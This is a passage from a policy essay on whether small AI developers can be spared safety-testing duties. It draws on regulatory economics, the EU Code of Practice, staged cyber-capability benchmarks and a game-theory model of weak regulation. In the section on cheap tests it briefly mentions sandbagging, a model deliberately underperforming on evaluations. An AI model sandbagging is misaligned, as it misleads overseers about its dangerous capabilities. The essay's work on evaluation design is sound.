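Chambers and McLaughlin looked at firms instead in a later paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group. They found that growth in an industry's regulation was associated with about 0.5% fewer small firms and no significant change in the number of large ones. The association was stronger after years of rapid regulatory growth. Other changes in those industries might explain part of the association, but the difference between small and large firms is what the theory of fixed costs would predict.

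The public doesn't always lose when a firm closes. Kaplow cites a study of American chlorine makers, which found that regulation reduced pollution mainly because plants with dirtier technology closed. Regulators who counted only closures would have judged the rule a failure. To judge a testing rule for AI, they would need to know which laboratories left the market and what their models could do.

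Relying on the threat of lawsuits to keep firms careful can create a related problem. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that the number of small companies increased greatly in hazardous industries exposed to liability. This suggests that dangerous work can move to firms with too few assets to pay for the harm, the weakness of liability discussed in the previous section. In AI, a rich company might let a partner with little money publish its riskiest model. The rules that count affiliates together would cover a subsidiary, but not necessarily a partner the company doesn't control.

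### Companies just below a reporting line

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies listed in the United States to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the result. Regulators repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and Congress later excused most of them from the auditor's check. Both acted because an audit takes a much larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's.

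Kaplow cites two studies of what followed. Feng Gao and colleagues found in 2009 that some firms stayed small to avoid the stricter requirements. Anthony Holder and colleagues found in 2013 that exempt firms' financial reporting was worse than that of firms only moderately above the exemption threshold.

Comparing firms of similar size is better than comparing a start-up with a giant, because they differ less in most other ways. It doesn't prove that the exemption caused the bad reporting. A company with something to hide has more reason than an honest one to stay below the size threshold, so firms whose accounts were already poor may have chosen to remain exempt. Either explanation should worry a regulator, since outside checks matter most for the firms keenest to avoid them.

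This case is the closest of the four to the external evaluation of AI models. The exemption removed an outside check, as Illinois does for small frontier developers, but the companies still had to publish accounts. Investors could also limit their losses from any one company's bad accounts by spreading their money across many companies, whereas the public can't protect itself from an untested model in this way.

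### French firms with 49 employees

French employers take on many duties when they reach 50 employees. *Why small isn't always beautiful*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the best-known study, lists several. Firms must share profits with employees, negotiate with the labour ministry before cutting jobs, and set up a works council to consult staff. Smaller firms are exempt because these duties would be disproportionately costly for them.

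Tax records show far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern to estimate what the duties cost. It treats them as a tax on labour that begins at 50 employees. A higher tax should lead more firms to stay just below 50 employees, leaving fewer above it. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, the paper estimates the tax that best fits the actual distribution of firm sizes.

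"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the difference comes from unemployment, because wages in France fall too little to offset the extra cost of labour. Workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. Some businesses split into smaller entities, worked their staff longer hours or hired more skilled people to stay below 50 employees.

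*Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) explains the same pattern differently. In its model, a firm pays a one-time cost of about a year's salary for an average worker when it first reaches 50 employees, then a payroll tax of only 0.04%. Removing the threshold would raise output per worker by just under 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same. The two studies measure different losses, but the gap between their estimates is too wide for a regulator to treat 3.4% as settled.

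The peak in firms with 49 employees may also be a product of under-reporting. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, which are much harder for employers to falsify than the number on a tax return. The peak disappeared in the rebuilt data. Between 2002 and 2015, about 50% of firms just below the threshold under-reported their workforce, compared with about 70% of those above it. Under-reporting by two was suddenly common among firms with 51 employees, as was under-reporting by three among those with 52, which brought both to 49.

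Many firms had therefore grown past 49 employees but reported 49 or fewer. Underreporting carried little risk, because the number on the tax return did not affect the tax they owed and inspectors had little interest in it. It was also useful, because unions and employees often had no other public figure for a firm's size. A firm with 53 employees could declare 49 and probably never be asked to set up a works council. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49.

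Askenazy and colleagues conclude that their findings "partly challenge" the belief that thresholds slow growth. The findings also undermine the cost estimates, which assume that firms above the threshold obey the law. If the distribution of firms by actual headcount is smooth around 50 employees, the threshold may have cost the economy less than estimated, and it may also have protected fewer workers than legislators intended.

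The same could happen with AI thresholds. Developers count their own training compute, so a report of 9.8 × 10^25 operations deserves as much suspicion as a tax return listing 49 employees. Regulators could check compute reports against bills from cloud providers, just as employee counts can be checked against payroll records. A developer is less likely to hold its sales below the $500 million threshold in the American state laws. It wouldn't turn away $50 million of business to avoid a $2 million testing bill, and the affiliate rules make it hard to split the company on paper.

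### Where the comparison with AI fails

Bradford's argument for exempting small firms works only if regulating a smaller firm brings a smaller benefit. This is true of works councils, which protect only the firm's own staff, and roughly true of factories, whose pollution depends on their output. Bradford therefore says that regulators should usually measure size by whatever quantity the rule's benefit rises with. For pollution, that is the amount discharged. Staff numbers or sales are suitable measures only if they closely track that amount.

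For dangerous AI models, the corresponding factors are what the model can do and how many people can use it. The theory therefore supports exempting weak models, whoever makes them, but not powerful models made by small developers.

Harm from exempting a small AI developer can also spread further than harm from exempting a small airline. If one of ten airlines skips its maintenance, passengers on the other nine are as safe as before, and a crash of a 19-seat aircraft can kill only the people on board and a few on the ground. But if ten developers publish equally capable models, and only nine have tested theirs and removed the most dangerous knowledge, someone planning an attack will download the tenth. One exemption can cancel much of the benefit of testing the other nine, and the exempt developer's model can spread to 100,000 computers without the developer hiring anyone.

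This applies mainly to deliberate misuse. When a model does harm by accident, such as by giving bad medical advice, the damage depends on how many people use it, so a small firm with few users resembles a small airline. A size exemption is easier to defend for duties aimed at such accidents, although the number of users would be a better measure than the number of staff.

Aviation regulators also had a lot of data. GAO could examine 300 accidents by small carriers in just three years, and the government could tighten the rules and then see the accident rate fall. Regulators can't learn about AI-assisted pandemics this way. They have to set the duties before there is a record of disasters, so they can't safely exempt small developers first and wait to see whether those developers do worse.

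### Who gains from strict rules?

Large firms may welcome a rule that hurts them if it hurts their rivals more. The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture holds that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Rasmusen (1991) treats government as the supplier of favourable policies and established firms as the source of demand. These policies may be barriers to newcomers, minimum prices or subsidies. A fixed testing cost could be such a barrier if small developers couldn't afford it and their customers went to companies that could.

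Environmental law offers some evidence of this. The economist Peter Pashigian argued that large and small plants have conflicting interests in pollution rules. Brock and Evans found in 1986 that plants grew larger on average in the industries where enforcement was heaviest. They saw no widespread extra burden on small business, but suspected that formal and informal exemptions had hidden it. None of this proves that large companies wrote the rules, since a company can gain from a law it didn't ask for.

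Small firms lobby too, as small shops did for the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricted discounts to large buyers. Bradford cites a study by Thomas Ross that found the act hurt the larger grocery chains more. If Garicano and colleagues are right, France's 50-employee threshold benefits small firms at the expense of workers. Douglas and Land Pejoska warn in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, that favourable treatment below a threshold also discourages small firms from growing. An exemption can therefore protect large companies from the small rivals most likely to challenge them.

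Established companies can also fairly complain that if the company of 5,000 spends $2 million on testing and the laboratory spends nothing, the laboratory can charge less for a model that puts the public at greater risk. Kaplow similarly argues that firms with few assets and little reputation to lose gain a competitive advantage from harm they will never pay for. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* makes the opposite case, noting that only half of small firms survive five years and citing research linking regulation to more failures among small firms but not large ones. Public funding for tests would answer both complaints better than an exemption.

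Large AI developers' public proposals are better evidence that these companies want fewer and more predictable rules than that they want to burden their rivals. Anthropic's framework would bind Anthropic and spare smaller developers, but in the simplest version of regulatory capture, a large company would want a lower threshold so that the rules also burdened start-ups. The draft bill based on the framework would also free Anthropic from the Illinois audits. A single national standard, which the technology trade group defends as a help to small businesses, would save the group's large members money too.

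The incentive to burden rivals is greater with open-weight models. A company that sells access through an API competes with models people can download for free, so it would gain from the monitoring and control duties that De Gregorio criticised. It would gain much less from a duty to test before release, because it would have to run most of the same tests itself. OpenAI and some other companies both sell API access and release open-weight models, so their interests are mixed. Legislators can check a proposal for regulatory capture by asking whether its supporters would have to do the same work for an equally dangerous model of their own.

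## Which duties can be made lighter without losing safety?

An exemption cuts a small developer's costs by removing the test itself. Regulators can also reduce the burden by letting a developer stop testing when cheap tests find nothing, rely on results for an earlier model, use tests that others have built, or write shorter reports. Each of these options gives up some information about the model, so a regulator has to ask whether that information might have revealed a danger.

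### Starting with cheap tests

Mougan and colleagues propose testing for each danger in stages. A developer starts with inexpensive methods, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails even simplified tasks, it is unlikely to manage real ones, and testing for that danger can stop. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to realistic tasks with software tools and longer running times. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

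The saving depends on how many models drop out early:

average cost = cost of the cheap test + share of models that go further × cost of the expensive test.

If every model takes a $500 test and 30% go on to a $100,000 test, testing costs an average of $30,500 per model, less than a third of the cost of giving every model the more expensive test.

The risk of this saving is that a dangerous model might score low on the cheap test. Testers may not have drawn out its full ability, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that wants to stop testing early also has a reason not to try hard. The first test should therefore save money by using a simple task, while still giving the model enough attempts and good tools.

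Mougan and colleagues compare possible tests by plotting each one's burden against its effectiveness. The burden includes the cost of building and running the test and how much it intrudes on the developer's business, for instance by interrupting a service. Effectiveness is how much the test reveals about the risk. An effective test resembles real conditions, detects meaningful changes in ability, measures something relevant to the danger, and follows sound scientific practice.

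Each testing method forms a curve on this graph, because testers can make any method more informative, but also more burdensome, by adding tasks, attempts or better tools. The regulator can discard tests below a minimum level of effectiveness, as well as any test that reveals no more than a less burdensome one. The remaining tests form a frontier, along which more information always means more burden, and the regulator has to choose a point on it.

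Mougan and colleagues consider a developer's size and release strategy when they weigh the burden, and these matter only for choosing a test from the frontier. A small firm might get a cheaper test than a large one would, but a test that falls below the minimum is uninformative whatever the firm's size. Mougan and colleagues also argue that the precautionary principle, which binds EU authorities, gives considerable weight to testing until the evaluators are confident. They do not say how much confidence a regulator may give up to spare a small firm, though much of the dispute is about this.

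Mougan and colleagues list the research that regulators would need. Nobody has established the minimum information a test must provide, or how to tell when two very different tests are equally informative. Researchers also need to find ways to make tests cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. Mougan and colleagues ask test developers to publish each test's burden and effectiveness alongside its results. Without such figures, a regulator has to draw the curves largely by judgment.

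### Three tests for hacking

Mougan and colleagues illustrate the method with an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) describes the cheapest test. It used a version of Nginx, a popular web server, with 14 flaws inserted by the organisers of a security competition. The model received the files that contained each flaw, was told what kind of error to cause, and had up to 15 attempts.

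The second comes from *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which uses 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. One flaw let a user of a service delete other people's projects. For each flaw, an agent is tested separately on finding it, exploiting it after being told about it, and repairing it, which makes 120 tasks. Zhang, Ji and colleagues installed each system by hand, filled its databases, reproduced every attack and checked every repair.

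*CyberGym* (2025) is the largest, with 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. For each flaw, an agent gets a description and the project's code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw.

| Test | Help given to the model | Burden | What the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | The files with the flaw and the type of error | About $1 to $327 per model to run | Failure is reassuring, but success is only a weak warning |
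| BountyBench | Anything from no hints to full details of the flaw | Many systems to set up, and higher running costs | Where in an attack the model gets stuck |
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw and all the code | Apparently the highest running costs of the three | A more precise score across many kinds of software |

Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three belong on the frontier because each can provide something that neither of the others provides for less. A regulator might start with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

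BountyBench shows why success on the cheapest test means little. The best agent found 12.5% of the flaws without hints, while another exploited 67.5% of them when given the details. A model that succeeds when testers point it to the right file may be unable to find that file itself. But a model that fails even with that help will probably fail without it too.

The precision of a test score also depends on the number of tasks. If a model succeeds half the time and the tasks are independent, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 ÷ number of tasks). At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about ±26 percentage points with 14 tasks and ±2.5 points with 1,507. A small test can therefore identify a model that can barely hack, but it can't reliably show which of two capable models is better.

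HonestCyberEval has also become too easy for a first test. An OpenAI model from September 2024 solved 13 of the 14 tasks, so a model near today's frontier would probably pass and have to take the harder tests. The software flaws in the tasks and their solutions have been public since 2024, so a newer model may have memorised them. In a first test, this is the safer kind of error because it leads to unnecessary testing rather than a missed danger.

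Near misses are more worrying. In one task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked the right part of the server but sent a web address too short to cause the error. It received the same score as a model with no idea what to do. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that such attempts can still help a developer or an automated tool find the flaw. A rule that lets developers stop after a failure should therefore require someone to read the failed attempts.

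None of the three tests covers everything an attacker does. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests whether AI systems can break into web applications and then make progress inside a simulated company network. It argues that such simulations should become a core part of risk evaluation. A model that is bad at finding new flaws may still use known ones well to move through a network, so a poor result on a test of finding flaws doesn't justify skipping the network simulation. The benchmark also has gaps, including phishing and attacks on cloud accounts.

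The European Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, also uses stages but is stricter about when testing can stop. Signatories run light, automated evaluations throughout a model's life and test further if the results call for it. They must still complete a full risk assessment before release, though they may reuse earlier work that remains valid. The recitals allow a simpler method than the state of the art if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A model's failure on a hacking test might rule out cyberattacks, but not behaviour that nobody has thought to test, so the laboratory must still do open-ended testing.

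### Comparing a model with an older one

The Code also lightens duties for developers whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. They compare the two models separately for each danger, so the new model may qualify for lighter duties on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

The older model must first qualify as a "safe reference model":

1. It reached the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
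2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the older one's design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think the older model's risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer does not foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the older model on relevant light benchmarks. The developer may disregard a negligible error, or a minor increase in ability that does not materially raise the risk.
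3. The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think it is higher.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for what it does not know. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

A model that qualifies does not need an outside evaluation for that danger, and its developer does not have to give outside researchers free access after release. A developer whose model qualifies for every danger it has identified can also stop sending the AI Office a new report every six months. Developers must still do in-house tests and open-ended testing.

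The rule does not mention size, but it will save large firms more work than small ones because it requires a developer to know enough about the older model. Under the Code, a developer counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about any model for which it has the weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment. A company that has released ten models can choose one of them as its reference, but the laboratory of 40 people may be releasing its first. It can't inspect a rival's closed model, and even a downloadable model may come without details of its training data or safeguards.

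Developers could reduce this imbalance by publishing more about their open models or by giving small firms confidential access to the details. An independent body could examine an open model once and confirm that it is suitable as a reference. Small developers would then have something to compare their first model with, and the AI Office would not need to lower any standard.

How a developer releases its model also matters. Suppose the laboratory sold access to its first model through an API and wants to publish the weights of its second. Even if the two models' scores are identical, users can remove the second model's safeguards, and the laboratory can't block them. This could materially raise the risk, so the second model might fail the last condition. To compare two open models fairly, the laboratory should retrain both to remove their refusals before testing them.

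The procedure's main safety drawback is the loss of outside evaluation. Light benchmarks can show that a model is no better at known tasks, but an outside evaluator might have noticed something that the benchmarks don't test and the developer's staff hadn't looked for. A model released before July 2025 can also meet the first condition for the reference model without having had a demanding test. And if a developer uses each new model as the reference for the next, small increases can add up to a large one. Requiring a reference model that outsiders had evaluated would address the last two problems.

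### Shared and public tests

A developer can also save money by using a test that someone else built, which loses less information than skipping the test. Several kinds of help already exist.

Free benchmarks are the most widely available. Ristea and Mavroudis published the code for their test, as did Zhang and colleagues, so the laboratory doesn't have to repeat months of manual work on 25 systems. Building new tests is getting easier too. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to help turn public records of software flaws into test environments, and produced 920 tasks from 139 projects, covering everything from finding a flaw to repairing it.

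Free safety tools still take work to use. François and colleagues found in 2025 that open safety tools often duplicated one another and did not work together, which made them more expensive to adopt. This affected users of open models most, since closed models usually have some built-in safeguards. The researchers also found too few benchmarks for images, sound and languages other than English.

Once a benchmark is online, its answers may end up in a model's training data, a problem that private tests can avoid. If every small developer relies on the same benchmark, they will all miss whatever it fails to measure. Free benchmarks can therefore replace much of the laboratory's routine testing, but not its attempts to break its own safeguards or its search for unexpected behaviour.

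Government evaluators can do work that a small firm can't afford, but their published tests suggest their capacity is limited. The British and American institutes tested three of the four open releases of 2026 described earlier, and only for cyber ability. The laws described earlier don't entitle a small laboratory to a government test, so the laboratory can't plan a release around one.

The Code mentions the European AI Office's help for small firms in its rules on outside evaluation before release and monitoring after release. It does not mention help with in-house tests, and it sets no funding amount or deadline for the Office to reply. A firm might also hesitate to ask the Office for help because the Office can fine it. A separate fund or testing body would avoid that conflict.

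Firms can also pool their research, as large developers have done by jointly funding biology trials. The Code's recitals recognise the advantages of sharing test methods and infrastructure. Brundage wanted the drafters to specify which duties firms could perform together, such as bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and research into protecting models from hostile states. The second draft set targets for how many parties a signatory should share good practice with. Brundage thought it would be more efficient for large firms to publish their methods and hold regular office hours for small firms that still had questions.

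Brundage's visiting assessors, who would work inside a firm for a week every few months, are a proposal and not an existing service. We can estimate how many people it would need. If 15 developers each had four visits a year from three specialists, that would be

15 × 4 × 3 = 180 weeks of work.

Four or five full-time specialists, each working 40 weeks a year, could do this work. If the number of developers grew to 200, the scheme would need 60 specialists, and people with this expertise are scarce.

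A week is also too short to evaluate a model properly. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious dangers. Visiting assessors could check what the laboratory had tested, question its staff and read the raw results, but somebody else would have to do most of the testing. Brundage's proposal would therefore reduce paperwork more than testing. He also suggested requiring less documentation from firms that gave evaluators deeper access to their models, so that an expert would see more of the model even though the regulator received less paperwork.

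### Shorter reports

Shortening a report loses little information if the developer still runs the tests and keeps the results. The Code lets small firms shorten their reports to the AI Office, but every signatory, including small firms, must keep a detailed description of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years and hand it over if the AI Office asks.

Some details are worth keeping even in a short report. The full version must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Attaching these takes almost no work, and they let a reader see whether the model really failed or the test software crashed. The hours spent, the tools provided and the number of attempts fit in a short table. Long accounts of the company's procedures are easier to leave out.

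The laboratory can save more by not writing the same thing twice. Brundage notes that companies already publish "system cards", documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. He wanted the EU to accept these and ask only for what was missing. The final Code partly does this by letting signatories refer to information they have already given the AI Office and cover several closely related models in one report. Brundage suggested that a small firm with no experience of system cards could reuse an assessor's write-up.

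Letting firms report less often is riskier than letting them write shorter reports. If a laboratory discovers that its reasons for considering a model safe no longer hold, the AI Office needs to know soon, even if the report is only a page long.

### Can a weak rule make AI less safe?

Lighter duties for one group can change how other developers behave. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a regulator, a "generalist" company that makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" company that adapts it for a particular use.

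The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level but not lower it. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything. Both care only about profit, and neither can get away with breaking the rules.

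In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in, and customers pay more for a safer product. Laufer and colleagues give an example in which revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If the companies share revenue equally, each one's profit is

½ × final safety − (own improvement)².

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist |
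|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the generalist finishes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the generalist has a reason to invest, because the specialist will add only 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can leave all the work to the specialist, which accepts because it still makes a tiny profit. Final safety is then slightly lower than with no law.

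When the law sets high enough minimums for both companies' safety investment, safety doubles and both earn more. Each wanted the other to invest more but could not trust it to do so without a legal requirement.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire. A minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway can't backfire. In simulations where the companies also invest in performance, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist sometimes backfired.

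This analysis covers two companies that are partners in the same product, and neither is defined by its size, so it does not model small-firm exemptions. The result is most relevant where a law exempts the maker of a general-purpose model and relies on the firms that adapt it, because the maker could then neglect safety and leave those firms to deal with the consequences.

Even then, the result applies poorly to an open release. If the laboratory gives its model away and earns nothing from products built on it, the companies aren't sharing revenue, so the proof doesn't cover them. Someone who downloads the model to attack a hospital also won't comply with a minimum safety level. The game therefore supports keeping duties on the original developer, but we can't use it to estimate how much an exemption would reduce safety.

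The paper gives less reason to worry about exempting small firms that adapt a model if the model's maker is regulated. In one of its examples, regulating only the maker of the general-purpose model slightly improved safety in all three specialised products. The EU's compute threshold for modifying a model creates roughly this situation, since most of those who adapt models fall below it and don't take on a provider's duties.

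### One release at two levels of ability

Suppose the 40-person laboratory has signed the Code and plans to publish the weights of a model in the systemic-risk class. After testers retrain the best existing open model to stop refusing, it solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks. After similar retraining, the laboratory's model solves 20 of the same tasks in the first case and 45 in the second.

| Duty | If the model solves 20 | If it solves 45 | Who does the work |
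|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests | May stop before the most expensive ones if the risk is already clear | Add long simulated attacks | The laboratory, using public benchmarks |
| Outside cyber evaluation | Not needed if the older model meets every condition for a reference, and the new one every condition for comparison | Required | Independent evaluators, perhaps with the AI Office's help |
| Tests for biological weapons and other dangers | No change | No change | The laboratory and outside evaluators |
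| Open-ended testing | No change | No change | The laboratory's own researchers |
| Protection of the weights before release | Not required if the model is weaker overall | Required, unless another open model is stronger overall | The laboratory |
| Report to the AI Office | Can be shorter | Can be shorter | The laboratory, perhaps reusing an evaluator's account |

The lower score saves less work than we might expect. If the best open model came out in 2026 and its developer never sent the AI Office a report, that model can't serve as a safe reference. The laboratory would then still need an outside evaluation, even though anyone could download a model that is better at hacking. Nor would the laboratory automatically get the security exemption, because that depends on its model's overall capabilities.

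A score of 20 also doesn't prove that the model is safe. If 20 is enough for serious attacks on hospitals, a higher-scoring open model doesn't make the risk acceptable. The laboratory should stop testing only if its model scores below the best open model and clearly below the level at which the laboratory would refuse to publish.

At 45, the laboratory needs to start planning its outside evaluation early. The Code suggests a public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, and describes at least another 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. Together, these steps would take at least eight weeks, not counting time to fix any faults. If no qualified evaluator applies, the laboratory may rely on its own tests under the exception described earlier.

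The laboratory could also sell access through an API before publishing the weights. The Code lists this delay as a possible safeguard, and the laboratory would earn some revenue while the tests continued. Publishing the weights later would also meet much of the duty to give outside researchers free access after release. The laboratory would still have to provide a version with the fewest safeguards if it had not published one.

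If the tests showed that people could use the weights, once published, to cause an unacceptable level of harm, the Code would require the laboratory, whatever its size, to keep the weights private until it had reduced the risk.
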